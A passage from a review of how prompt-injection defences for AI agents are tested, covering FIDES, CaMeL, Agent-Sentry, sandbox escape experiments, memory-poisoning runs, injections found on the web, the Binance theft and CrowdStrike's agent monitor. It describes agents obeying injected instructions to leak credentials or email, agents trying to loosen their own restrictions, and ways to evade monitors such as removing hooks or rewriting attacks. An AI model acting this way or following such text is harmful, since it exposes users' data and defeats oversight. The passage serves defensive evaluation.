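The functions are wrong in both directions. One Slack goal is to invite an outsider, and the function checks only whether the agent called the invitation tool. Costa and colleagues found that it therefore counted a call FIDES had blocked as a successful attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found the opposite error by issuing the attacker's tool calls directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. Some of these calls ran with no defence in place and still didn't count, because the goal depended on an earlier step that the agent had not taken. An attack that removes a user scored 0% even against the undefended agent, so a 0% on that attack is no evidence that a defence works.

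The task-completion score is also imperfect. Costa and colleagues saw an agent receive credit for guessing the right hotel to recommend, even though it could not read any hotel ratings.

### What the rules stop, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with the attack that had worked best against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and corrected the miscounts by hand. The first column of figures gives the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o. The other columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments, for GPT-4o and for o1, a stronger reasoning model.

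| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The rules block the attacks, since they reduced thefts and other hijacks to zero even for the ordinary agent. Without them, FIDES still allowed 21, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. The rules make the agent less useful, but the variables recover some of that loss, and a better model recovers more. GPT-4o often mixed up the names of the variables.

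The zeros are largely a result of how the tests were set up. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so the testers labelled it themselves, marking a field as untrusted if the benchmark placed an injection in it. Every attack therefore started from a field already marked as untrusted. That is a reasonable way to test the code, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know where the attacks will come from.

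Much of the lost usefulness is intentional. A typical banking task is to read a file and pay the bill described in it, which means following instructions in a document. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend in this way on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the rules because the benchmark ignores that an ordinary agent in a real product has to ask a person before each consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. The ordinary agent finished 24.3%, the ordinary agent with rules 35.5% and FIDES 50.1%. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. It runs on FIDES but tells the model the rules,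 so the model can avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks in the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. Later reruns of CaMeL, all by developers of competing defences, found much larger losses:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) recorded no successful attack in 629 tests. CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29.9% without one.
- *Kairos* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 0.4%. CaMeL completed 37.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 72.0% for the undefended agent.
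- Sequeira and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks. It took 26.6 seconds per task, about six times as long as their own system.

The three agree on security, but their usefulness figures are less certain because each team chose its own models and had to adapt CaMeL's code or policies to its test. CaMeL's completion rate in *SecureClaw* barely changed under attack, which is expected because its planner never sees the attacker's text.

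CaMeL does worst when the user's request leaves the steps open. Sequeira and colleagues cite a result in which it completed no tasks on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Nearly all defences with near-perfect scores elsewhere struggled on that benchmark. Open-ended requests are also the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to find one in the content.

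Ma and colleagues also tested the defences against an attacker who adapts. A language model rewrote each injection several times, given only the success rates of earlier versions. One classifier had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, only Progent withstood the rewritten ones. Progent uses rules to limit which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, so, like CaMeL and FIDES, it doesn't have to recognise the injection.

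### Agent-Sentry: learning the rules from past runs

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent need someone to write their policies. Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, learns its policies from records of earlier runs. For each tool call, it notes which tools the agent used before and where each argument came from, then applies up to three checks. The first compares this pattern with known benign and malicious runs. If the result is unclear, the second looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier benign runs. If the call is still unresolved, a language model judges it by comparing the action with the user's request.

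Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of injections that had worked on an undefended agent, while allowing 95.1% of benign runs. But these results come from the same runs the system had learned its rules from. Its results on runs it had not seen are lower, mainly for benign work.

| How Agent-Sentry learned | Attacks stopped | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the test runs themselves | 94.3% | 95.1% |
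| Rules from four fifths of the runs, tested on the rest | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Rules from a separate, larger collection of runs | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Trained classifier (with some extra runs), tested on the rest | 91.2% | 69.1% |

It stopped roughly one in eight new benign runs, or one in five when the rules came from the separate collection. Sequeira and colleagues argue that it would do better at a company with plenty of records than on a benchmark with 126 benign runs, which is likely but untested.

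Agent-Sentry also gives a weaker kind of assurance than CaMeL or FIDES. It relies on the acting model to report where each argument came from, and an injection could make those reports false. The software catches some false reports by checking them against the text of the sources. When no learned rule matches a call, the first check lets it through. The test replayed recorded runs, so no agent could react to a block and try another way. Changing the style of the injection made little difference, with between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks stopped, but nobody wrote attacks specifically to get past Agent-Sentry. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it would not reliably catch an attack disguised as ordinary content, such as a forged bill that differs from the genuine one only in the bank account to be paid.

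### What the guarantee leaves out

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the user's data that look the same to an attacker, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made. Then

if d₁ and d₂ look the same, g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same

This property means the calls don't copy secret data to any place the attacker can see, but it doesn't cover which calls the agent chose to make. If a hijacked agent opens one page when a secret digit is odd and another when it is even, the attacker learns one bit of the secret, as in ZombieAgent's letter-by-letter theft. The proof doesn't cover timing either. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover the agent's choice of calls but judged it too restrictive for a useful agent.

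An attacker may also be able to see which calls were refused, for example through an error message or a log. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) treats an attacker who can see refusals as a separate kind of observer, because a defence that is secure against one observer may leak to another. The paper uses a proof-checking program to analyse 25 small example agents. It counts an agent as secure if an attacker learns nothing from an injection that the same agent would not also reveal with a model that never obeys injections. A monitor that refuses everything passes that test, so testers also need to measure how many tasks the agent completes.

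The guarantee mostly doesn't cover text that the agent writes to its own user. An injection can still make an agent recommend the attacker's hotel or give a false summary, and FIDES and Agent-Sentry don't try to prevent that. By default, FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. But in EchoLeak, the data leaked through the reply, when the browser loaded an image. Costa and colleagues mention that a developer can apply the rules to replies as well. A product that displays images or links would need to do this.

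The proofs also assume that the policies and labels are correct. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed an honest policy author and did not address that author's mistakes. Such mistakes are easy to make. Costa and colleagues' published rules for AgentDojo include none for reading a web page. This is harmless in a simulation, but a live request can carry data in its address, as ShadowLeak did. Their software also uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though someone may have shared it more widely.

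In a system with several agents, labels can also be lost when one agent sends a message to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies injections that start in a database and cross from one agent to the next. If the second agent treats the first agent's message as its user's request, its planner treats the attacker's text as a trusted instruction.

Finally, a person can override the rules. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES and PRUDENTIA asked the user to approve any call that broke a rule. No attack could succeed on AgentDojo, assuming the user rejected every malicious call. People who approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did, would remove much of that protection. PRUDENTIA asks less often, but one approval can cover several actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark the whole email as trusted instead of approving ten actions. If the email contains an injection,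 this also makes the attacker's text trusted.

Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, but the approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. An injected call can then send out private data first and use up the approval, so the monitor refuses the user's own reply. Approving the exact text of the reply prevents this theft, but an attacker who can time the messages still learns whether the private data is identical to the reply.

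## Telling a real block from other zeros: two studies of 2026

A test can report no leaks even when no defence acted. One of AgentDojo's attacks scored 0% against an unprotected agent, and the entropy check in *Silent Egress* scored 0% when there were no attempts for it to check. Two studies from 2026 help distinguish such results from real blocks because they re-examined their own runs and identified what, if anything, had stopped each attack.

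### Ninety-four commands that should have failed

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a set of checks between an agent and Windows. One program approves or denies each action the agent proposes, another carries out the approved ones, and a sandbox limits which files those actions can change. Jing tested the checks with many kinds of dangerous commands, such as deleting protected files or changing system settings, but not specifically with data theft. The success rates don't apply to data theft, so only the scoring method is useful here.

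For the main results, Jing simulated the sandbox with a program that predicted what the sandbox would refuse. To check the simulation, Jing had an agent try 94 commands in the real sandbox, all of which the policy should deny. The agent worked on a copy of the installation, because a command that succeeded on the original could have deleted the checks.

A denial could appear in the shell, the program that runs typed commands, which returns a recognisable marker when it refuses a command. It could also appear at the approval layer, which asks a person for wider access and refuses if nobody answers. The remaining runs showed no sign of a denial, and in those the command may have done its damage, run without changing anything or never started. Jing therefore put each command into exactly one of seven classes.

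| What happened | Commands | Did it test the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell or tool refused, with a denial marker | 57 | Yes |
| Approval layer refused | 4 | Yes |
| Command took effect | 5 | Yes |
| Command ran but changed nothing | 11 | No |
| Command could not run in this installation | 10 | No |
| The model itself refused | 5 | No |
| Inconclusive | 2 | No |

Only 66 of the 94 runs could be evaluated, and the command took effect in five of those, or 7.6% (95% interval about 3% to 17%). Dividing by all 94 would have given 5.3%, but it would have counted the other 28 commands as blocked by the sandbox when the sandbox stopped none of them.

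The five commands the model refused have to be counted separately from the 61 denials because they never reached the sandbox. With a different model or a more persuasive request, they might have. The refusals are easy to miscount because, added to the denials, they also come to 66, the number of evaluable runs. Jing points out that the two sets of 66 are different and only happen to be the same size.

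The approval layer's four refusals depended on no user being present. A user could have been asked for wider access, and Jing notes that people can be persuaded. If a user had agreed all four times and the commands had worked, nine of 66 (13.6%) would have taken effect.

Of the five commands that took effect, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox allows changes. In the fourth case, scratch files that the agent had created for itself made the result unclear. The fifth command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, and the system reported success with no denial marker. Jing counts only this one as a genuine escape, a rate of 1 in 66, or 1.5%. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 8%.

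### Commands that would have failed anyway

A denial marker proves that something refused the command, but not that the sandbox did, because Windows has file permissions of its own. Jing reran the commands with the sandbox off and everything else unchanged, leaving out six that could have reached the live installation. In 45 of the remaining 88 pairs of runs (51%), the command was refused with the sandbox on and ran with it off. None changed in the other direction. If the sandbox had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all 45 would go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5^45, or about 6 in 100 trillion.

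The sandbox clearly works, but at least ten of the 61 denied commands would have failed without it. Even if all six omitted commands were among those denied, 55 remain, and no more than 45 of those ran once the sandbox was off. Jing warns that a block rate overstates the sandbox's contribution if it mixes the sandbox's own denials with ordinary permission errors.

A bug can also produce denials. In an early version of Jing's software, two kinds of request always crashed, and the code turned each crash into a denial. This made the software look stricter than it was, and the fault was not visible in the overall figures. A broken network proxy would also block every theft, along with all legitimate traffic.

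A defence can also get false credit for stopping a command that could not have worked. Jing removed five attacks from the main benchmark because their disguise had garbled the command's name, so Windows would have rejected them even with no defence in place.

### A simulation with the right total and the wrong cases

With the simulated sandbox, 9 of 117 attacks (7.7%) in the main benchmark succeeded. This rate matches the real sandbox's 7.6% only by coincidence, since the simulation predicted a rate of 3.0% on the 66 commands behind the 7.6% figure. Across all 94 commands, the simulation predicted that five would take effect, but five different ones did. The two sandboxes agreed on 84 of the 94 commands, fewer than the 89 that a program would have gotten right by always predicting failure.

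Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it. The real sandbox blocked all writes outside the workspace but not every deletion, and the escape was a deletion. Testers can make a similar mistake about network barriers. A simulation that treated ChatGPT's code sandbox as cut off from the internet would have missed the DNS leak that Check Point found.

### A document that never arrived

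In Leong's memory experiments, the agent works through four separate sessions. It first looks up company rules in a document library and saves them to its memory, then does two unrelated tasks, and finally drafts a project email. A hostile document in the library, disguised as a compliance notice, contains an instruction to send copies of outgoing email to the attacker's address. Leong counts a theft when the model sends an email with that address among the recipients. Searching for the address anywhere in the call would have overcounted. In a side experiment, that search flagged 548 runs, but in 46 of them the address appeared only as a note in the text of the email, so the attacker would have received nothing.

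In an early screen, 21 models leaked nothing in 210 runs, but the library did not contain the hostile document. The agents looked for rules, found none and had no injection to follow. Four Gemini models accounted for 40 of those runs. Zero leaks in 40 runs would normally put the true leak rate below 9%, but these runs did not test whether the models would follow an injection. With the document in place, the same four models each leaked in 1 to 10 of their 10 runs.

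Besides the missing document, there was a programming error in the memory tool. The tool discarded the text of each saved rule and kept only a label, so an agent could leak data only if it read the document again. Leong fixed the tool and repeated the runs, so the two faults can be compared.

| Model | No document, faulty memory | Document present, faulty memory | Document present, memory repaired |
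|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 9 of 40 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 10 | 21 of 172 | 10 of 10 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the missing document explains nearly all of the difference. For GPT-5.1, the memory fault mattered more. Leong confirmed this by running the test with the fault restored and with it repaired on the same day. GPT-5.1 leaked in 0 of 10 runs with the fault and 10 of 10 without it. Leong has withdrawn the earlier conclusion that leading models store hostile rules but rarely act on them.

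Even a logged call to the memory tool was poor evidence that the attack had reached the agent's memory. GPT-5.6 Terra saved something in 8 of 10 runs, but when Leong read the memory back after the first session, it never contained the attacker's address.

Faulty delivery can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark whose software never delivered 39 of its 43 attacks but counted every one as a trial. The agent instead received the test environment's default text. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on that benchmark had been 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed it in none.

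The old scoring contributed to the error because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. On 258 recorded runs, this rule gave a success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent had asked the tool to do gave 1.2%. Shaw cautions that the corrected 0% does not show that the model is safe, since the attacks were subtle and nobody adapted them to the model.

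### Sessions that ended too early

Claude Opus 5 saved nothing in any of Leong's 10 runs, and Leong first classed it as resistant to injection. Leong then found that a content filter had ended every session in which the agent fetched a document. The model returned an empty reply, which the test software treated as the end of the session. Opus 5 never got as far as deciding whether to save the rule, so Leong reclassified it as not evaluable. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 0 of 10, but in eight of those runs it wrote that it would not save the rule.

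The filter might still protect users, because it stopped the agent. Leong couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service that relayed the requests, or what triggered it. The library held the hostile documents alongside a legitimate one, and a search usually returned all of them. Running the same sessions with only harmless documents would show whether the filter reacts to the attack or to any document.

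Some models can't carry out an attack because they can't use tools. Shaw classed the security of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, as unmeasurable because it failed all ten trivial tool tasks.

Leaving out runs can also make a defence look better than it is, so the rule for excluding them should not depend on the result. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested a check that stops an agent from loosening its own restrictions. They left out any run that ended in an error or a timeout before the agent called a tool, then recalculated the results with those runs included. The check's block rate hardly changed, but with one version of the check, the share of legitimate changes that succeeded fell from 20 of 32 (63%) to 20 of 36 (56%).

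### One added sentence

One of Leong's defences removed the tool that recalls saved facts from memory. With that tool removed, GPT-5.1 leaked in 0 of 10 runs in one experiment and in 74 of 99 in another. In the second experiment, the request to draft the email also told the agent to use its judgement and not ask for clarification. This extra instruction may explain much of the difference, because an agent that has no recall tool and can't ask questions has a reason to search the library again. The agent had done so in all 74 leaks.

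Leong doesn't attribute the difference to the sentence, because the experiments differed in other ways. One removed the recall tool from all four sessions, and the other removed it only from the last. They took place about two months apart, and the second used the faulty memory. To isolate the sentence's effect, a tester would need two sets of runs on the same day that differed only in that sentence. Whatever the cause, a tester who had run only the first experiment would have reported that the defence worked.

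### What a tester has to record

A tester needs four records from every run to tell the five possible outcomes apart.

| The model received the hostile text and the session continued | The agent issued the outgoing call | A defence logged a denial | The canary reached the attacker's server | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | No | Not evaluable |
| Yes | No | – | No | No attempt |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked attempt |
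| Yes | Yes | No | No | Failed for another reason |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Completed exfiltration |

If the canary arrives but the log shows no outgoing call, the data took a route that the log doesn't cover, such as an image that the user's browser loaded.

**Proof of delivery** is the text that the software sent to the model, which may differ from the text the tester planted. Shaw's software won't start if the planned location of an injection doesn't exist. Hossain and Mahmud routed their agent's traffic through a logging program and found a fault that the ordinary transcripts didn't show. After the first step of a task, their software had been placing the user's request below the actions the agent had taken in response to it. In 23 of 36 replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 remarked that the change had already been made before the user asked.

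**Proof of an attempt** has to come from the details of the call, including its destination and contents. Hossain and Mahmud's software also has a gate that blocks risky actions after the agent has read untrusted text. No harmful action went through in three runs on two models with six hostile web pages, but the models attempted none, so the runs didn't test the gate. Their test of the check on the agent's own restrictions was more informative. The models tried to make a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases, all in response to ordinary requests, and the check stopped every one. With no failures in 65 attempts, the Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.6%.

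**The denial and its source** show which layer blocked the action. The record should come from that layer and not from the agent's account, because Jing's first automatic checks for denials searched for keywords and also matched ordinary prose. A denial alone doesn't show that anyone tried to steal data. *Permission Denied* (2026) studied coding agents doing programming tasks under a strict security policy. The policy stopped at least one action in 675 of 2,051 trials, and 500 trials included a refused network connection.

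The tester can therefore count a denial as a blocked theft only if it matches the attacker's address or the canary. Counting runs is also safer than counting denials, because agents that met a network block kept trying and averaged 10.5 denials per trial. *Permission Denied* used only logs verified as complete, since a truncated log can make it look as though nothing happened.

**The attacker's side of the connection** shows whether the data arrived. Neither Jing nor Leong had this record. Jing's commands sent no data, so the nearest equivalent was to check whether the decoy files survived. Leong's email tool was simulated and the logs don't include its response, so the thefts count only as attempts, although nothing in the test would have stopped them. Testing for data theft requires a real receiving server and a log of DNS lookups as well as web requests, because a lookup can leak data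 even if the connection that follows is refused.

**A control run with enforcement off** shows that the attack works when nothing stops it. Hossain and Mahmud did a simple version of this before they called any model. With the check off, they wrote each forbidden setting to a copy of the agent's settings file and read it back to confirm that the change was possible. For agents that run on a company's servers, runs with and without the defence should alternate on the same day, because the company can change the model behind a name. GPT-5.5 leaked in 0 of Leong's 10 runs on one day and in 8 of 30 on the next, though chance could also explain that gap.

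An attack tested with the defence turned off can do real damage. In Jing's first attempt, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. A check after each command caught the change. Jing restored the file and repeated the runs without the commands that could reach it. In an exfiltration test, the secret should be a canary (a fake secret), and the attacker's server should belong to the tester.

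## Attempts by real attackers, and blocks reported by vendors

A tester can follow a planted canary from the hostile page to the collecting server, but nobody has that view of a real attack. Reports of attacks "in the wild" often merge three separate claims: that someone published an injection, that an agent obeyed it, and that data left as a result. A copy of the page proves the first claim. Proving the second requires a log of what the agent did, and proving the third requires a record from the receiving end or from the network the data crossed.

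### Injections on live web pages

Two studies published a day apart in April 2026 looked for injections on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were research papers and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. Google's Gemini model then picked out text that seemed out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

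Most of the real injections Google found were pranks, guidance for AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number tried to steal data, and the example Google shows was a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the theft techniques researchers published in 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

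That conclusion is partly a result of the method, because a search for stock phrases finds crude injections. The page that made GPT-4o leak its token in the framing-gap experiment described the leak as a routine signature, and a search like Google's would probably have missed it. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording and that the archive lacks most social media. The archive also contains no private email, which ShadowLeak and EchoLeak used to reach their targets. A page that shows its hidden text only to an AI company's fetching tool, as Ayush Paul's did, would look harmless to the archive's crawler.

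Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no counts. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance. The monthly archives also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it allowed for this.

The other study, from the security firm Forcepoint, is Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani searched the firm's monitoring data for four stock phrases and described ten pages that contained injections.

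| What the text told an agent to do | Pages |
|---|---|
| Promote the site or its author | 2 |
| Refuse to answer or to process the page | 2 |
| Send money | 2 |
| Change the content of its answer | 1 |
| Delete files | 1 |
| Open an administration page | 1 |
| Send an API key | 1 |

The request for an API key is in a comment in the page's code, which browsers do not display. It addresses AI assistants and tells human readers to ignore it. It also tells the assistant not to analyse the code or reveal "the flag", which Sewani interprets as an attempt to hide the injection. But "flag" is the usual word for the secret string that players look for in hacking contests, so the page may be part of a puzzle whose author didn't want players to solve it with AI. The text Sewani quotes includes no address to send the key to, so an agent that obeyed it might just show the key to its own user.

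Several of the other pages look like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, one tries to insert the word "cows" into summaries, and one has the label "AI funnies". A more worrying page asks the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal and includes the payment link and every step the agent would need to take. Sewani suspects organised tooling because the injections resemble one another, but he found the pages by searching for the same four phrases, so some resemblance is inevitable.

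Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows, but his evidence covers only the pages, and he does not show that an agent read or obeyed any of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* repeated his full account, though it also called several of the examples fairly innocuous.

In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had published a similar study, *Fooling AI Agents*. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the study documented 22 techniques and what it described as the first observed use of an injection to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. That is a real criminal use, but its aim was not to steal data.

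### Why a real theft would be hard to confirm

Scans of web pages record only what people publish, so they can't establish whether an injected agent has stolen data for a real attacker. Forcepoint tested whether an agent follows injected instructions, but in a laboratory. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, defined success in advance, then hid an instruction in an email and gave the email to a summariser with no defences. The attack worked every time.

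Microsoft and Varonis reported no known victims of EchoLeak and CoSnitch, but such statements are only as reliable as the records they are based on. Attacks like ShadowLeak and the Claude Cowork upload would have left the victim few traces, so a company could lose data in either of these ways without noticing. The shortage of confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

An AI tool's role in a theft may be unclear even when the theft itself is obvious, as in the largest theft of 2026.

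### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, but North Korea has denied this. Binance's incident report, quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods.

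The attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and had him download code containing malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the first engineer's computer and a third engineer's. The first engineer's computer held a token that let him deploy software. Nine days later the attackers used his credentials to run a script from the third engineer's computer, reached the service that signs Binance's transactions, and emptied the wallets.

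Binance has not explained how the AI tool helped. According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, its report did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it to take over the laptops. Three explanations fit the published facts:

- The attackers used the tool as the second engineer, whose computer they controlled, and it had access to his colleagues' machines. They would have been giving it orders as its user, with no injection.
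- They planted instructions in something the tool read while it was working for the other two engineers. This would be indirect prompt injection.
- They exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool, or altered the tool so that it delivered malware.

ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions "a flaw" in the tool, which favours the third explanation, but the Binance statements it quotes refer only to compromised tooling. Press accounts also disagree about what the attackers took over. The ITPro article and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) say it was the engineers' wallets, while The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* says it was their computers, which fits the later steps better.

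UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the new element of the attack. Segal notes that the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, did not require a language model. His view does not settle the question either, because the use of the tool would be new under all three explanations.

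The public record therefore doesn't show whether anyone injected instructions into Binance's tool, though the tool's logs and the text it was reading on 20 October could. An injection would have helped the attackers move between computers, but the money left through the signing service nine days later.

Binance has invited three outside security firms to audit it. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would again limit staff to the information their jobs require. Under any of the three explanations, narrower permissions would have reduced what the attackers could reach.

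### CrowdStrike's demonstration

Security vendors are better placed than most victims to see attempts, because their software runs on their customers' computers. The best-known block reported by a vendor took place in a stage demonstration. On 1 September 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, a program that monitors AI agents on the computers where they run. The only detailed description of the demonstration is a second-hand account in *The agent was told to take the keys* (Churchill, 2026), which relies on the news site Crypto Briefing and on material from CrowdStrike's conference.

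Claude Code read text containing a hidden instruction to steal the machine's Amazon cloud credentials, and made a tool call to do it. Guardian gave the call a risk score of 90, rated it critical and blocked it before any credentials left. It then stopped 12 similar attempts by other agents in the same environment.

This account describes both an attempt and a denial, which is more than many published tests report. The agent had followed the injection, so the model's resistance to it can't explain why the credentials stayed on the machine. Anthropic's February exercise had the same target but no reported rerun with a barrier in place, and a stage demonstration can't substitute for that test. The account does not state which Claude model was running or whether Claude Code's own sandbox was on, and it mentions no run without Guardian to show that the theft would otherwise have succeeded.

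CrowdStrike had included such a comparison in *Stopping AI Agent Attacks*, a video for the product's predecessor. A résumé with invisible instructions made the agent OpenClaw leak API tokens. The company then replayed the attack with its software turned on, which blocked it. The comparison is soundly designed, but it covers only one attack, which CrowdStrike chose.

CrowdStrike's launch statement (2026) describes Guardian's purpose but does not mention the demonstration. It gives no block rate, false alarm rate or results from an outside tester.

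The 13 reported blocks can't be turned into a rate without the number of attempts. Even if they were all the attempts in that environment, the true share getting through could be as high as 23% by the Wilson interval. If another 13 thefts went unnoticed, Guardian stopped only half, and its list of blocks would be the same. Binance similarly told the press that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but the security software on its engineer's computer did not detect the malware from the fake interview.

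False alarms matter because agents make so many harmless calls. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, ten of which are thefts. A monitor that catches all ten but also blocks 0.4% of the harmless calls, the rate Anthropic gives for Claude Code's auto mode, stops about 4,000 legitimate actions. Only about one block in 400 is a theft. Staff who review the blocks will soon approve them without looking, or ask for a higher blocking threshold, which lets more thefts through.

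Forcepoint's response to its ten pages has the same problem on a small scale. The firm says its product blocks addresses that carry injections, and its list of addresses to watch for includes all ten sites. A customer's agent would then be blocked from reading an ordinary blog because its owner hid a joke about corn in it.

An attacker who knows about Guardian would also try to send the credentials in a way that resembles everyday work, such as a proposed code change on GitHub. Guardian's score of 90 and verdict of "anomalous" suggest that it estimates how suspicious a call looks, which would make it a classifier that can stop the action. Churchill's argument that a check of this kind can't be persuaded because it doesn't reason holds for a fixed rule, such as a destination allow-list, but an attacker doesn't have to persuade a classifier to get past it. Rewritten attacks got past a classifier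 in the tests by Ma and colleagues, and CrowdStrike has published no comparable test of Guardian.

Churchill also points out that the demonstration did not show whether an agent can turn the monitor off. According to Churchill, Guardian works through hooks, which are programs that Claude Code runs before each tool call. If the agent can edit the settings that list its hooks, an injection can remove the check and then steal the credentials, so the check would not count as enforcement. At Churchill's firm, Workloft, only a person can lift the equivalent block, by setting a variable before the agent starts.

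A hook also checks only the call itself, so it could miss a theft by a script inside something the agent installs, as in the two NemoClaw thefts. CrowdStrike writes that Guardian links each prompt to what programs then do on the computer, including their use of files, credentials and the network. If that works, Guardian could catch such a script, and replaying the NemoClaw thefts would be a good test.

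CrowdStrike could supply much of what is missing from its own data. Churchill reports that the company says it monitors about 160 million agent instances. It could publish how many tool calls Guardian checked, how many it stopped, and what human reviewers found in a random sample of both stopped and allowed calls. The review could also find real attacks, because a blocked call that matched an attacker's hidden text on a customer's machine would prove that an agent had obeyed that text.
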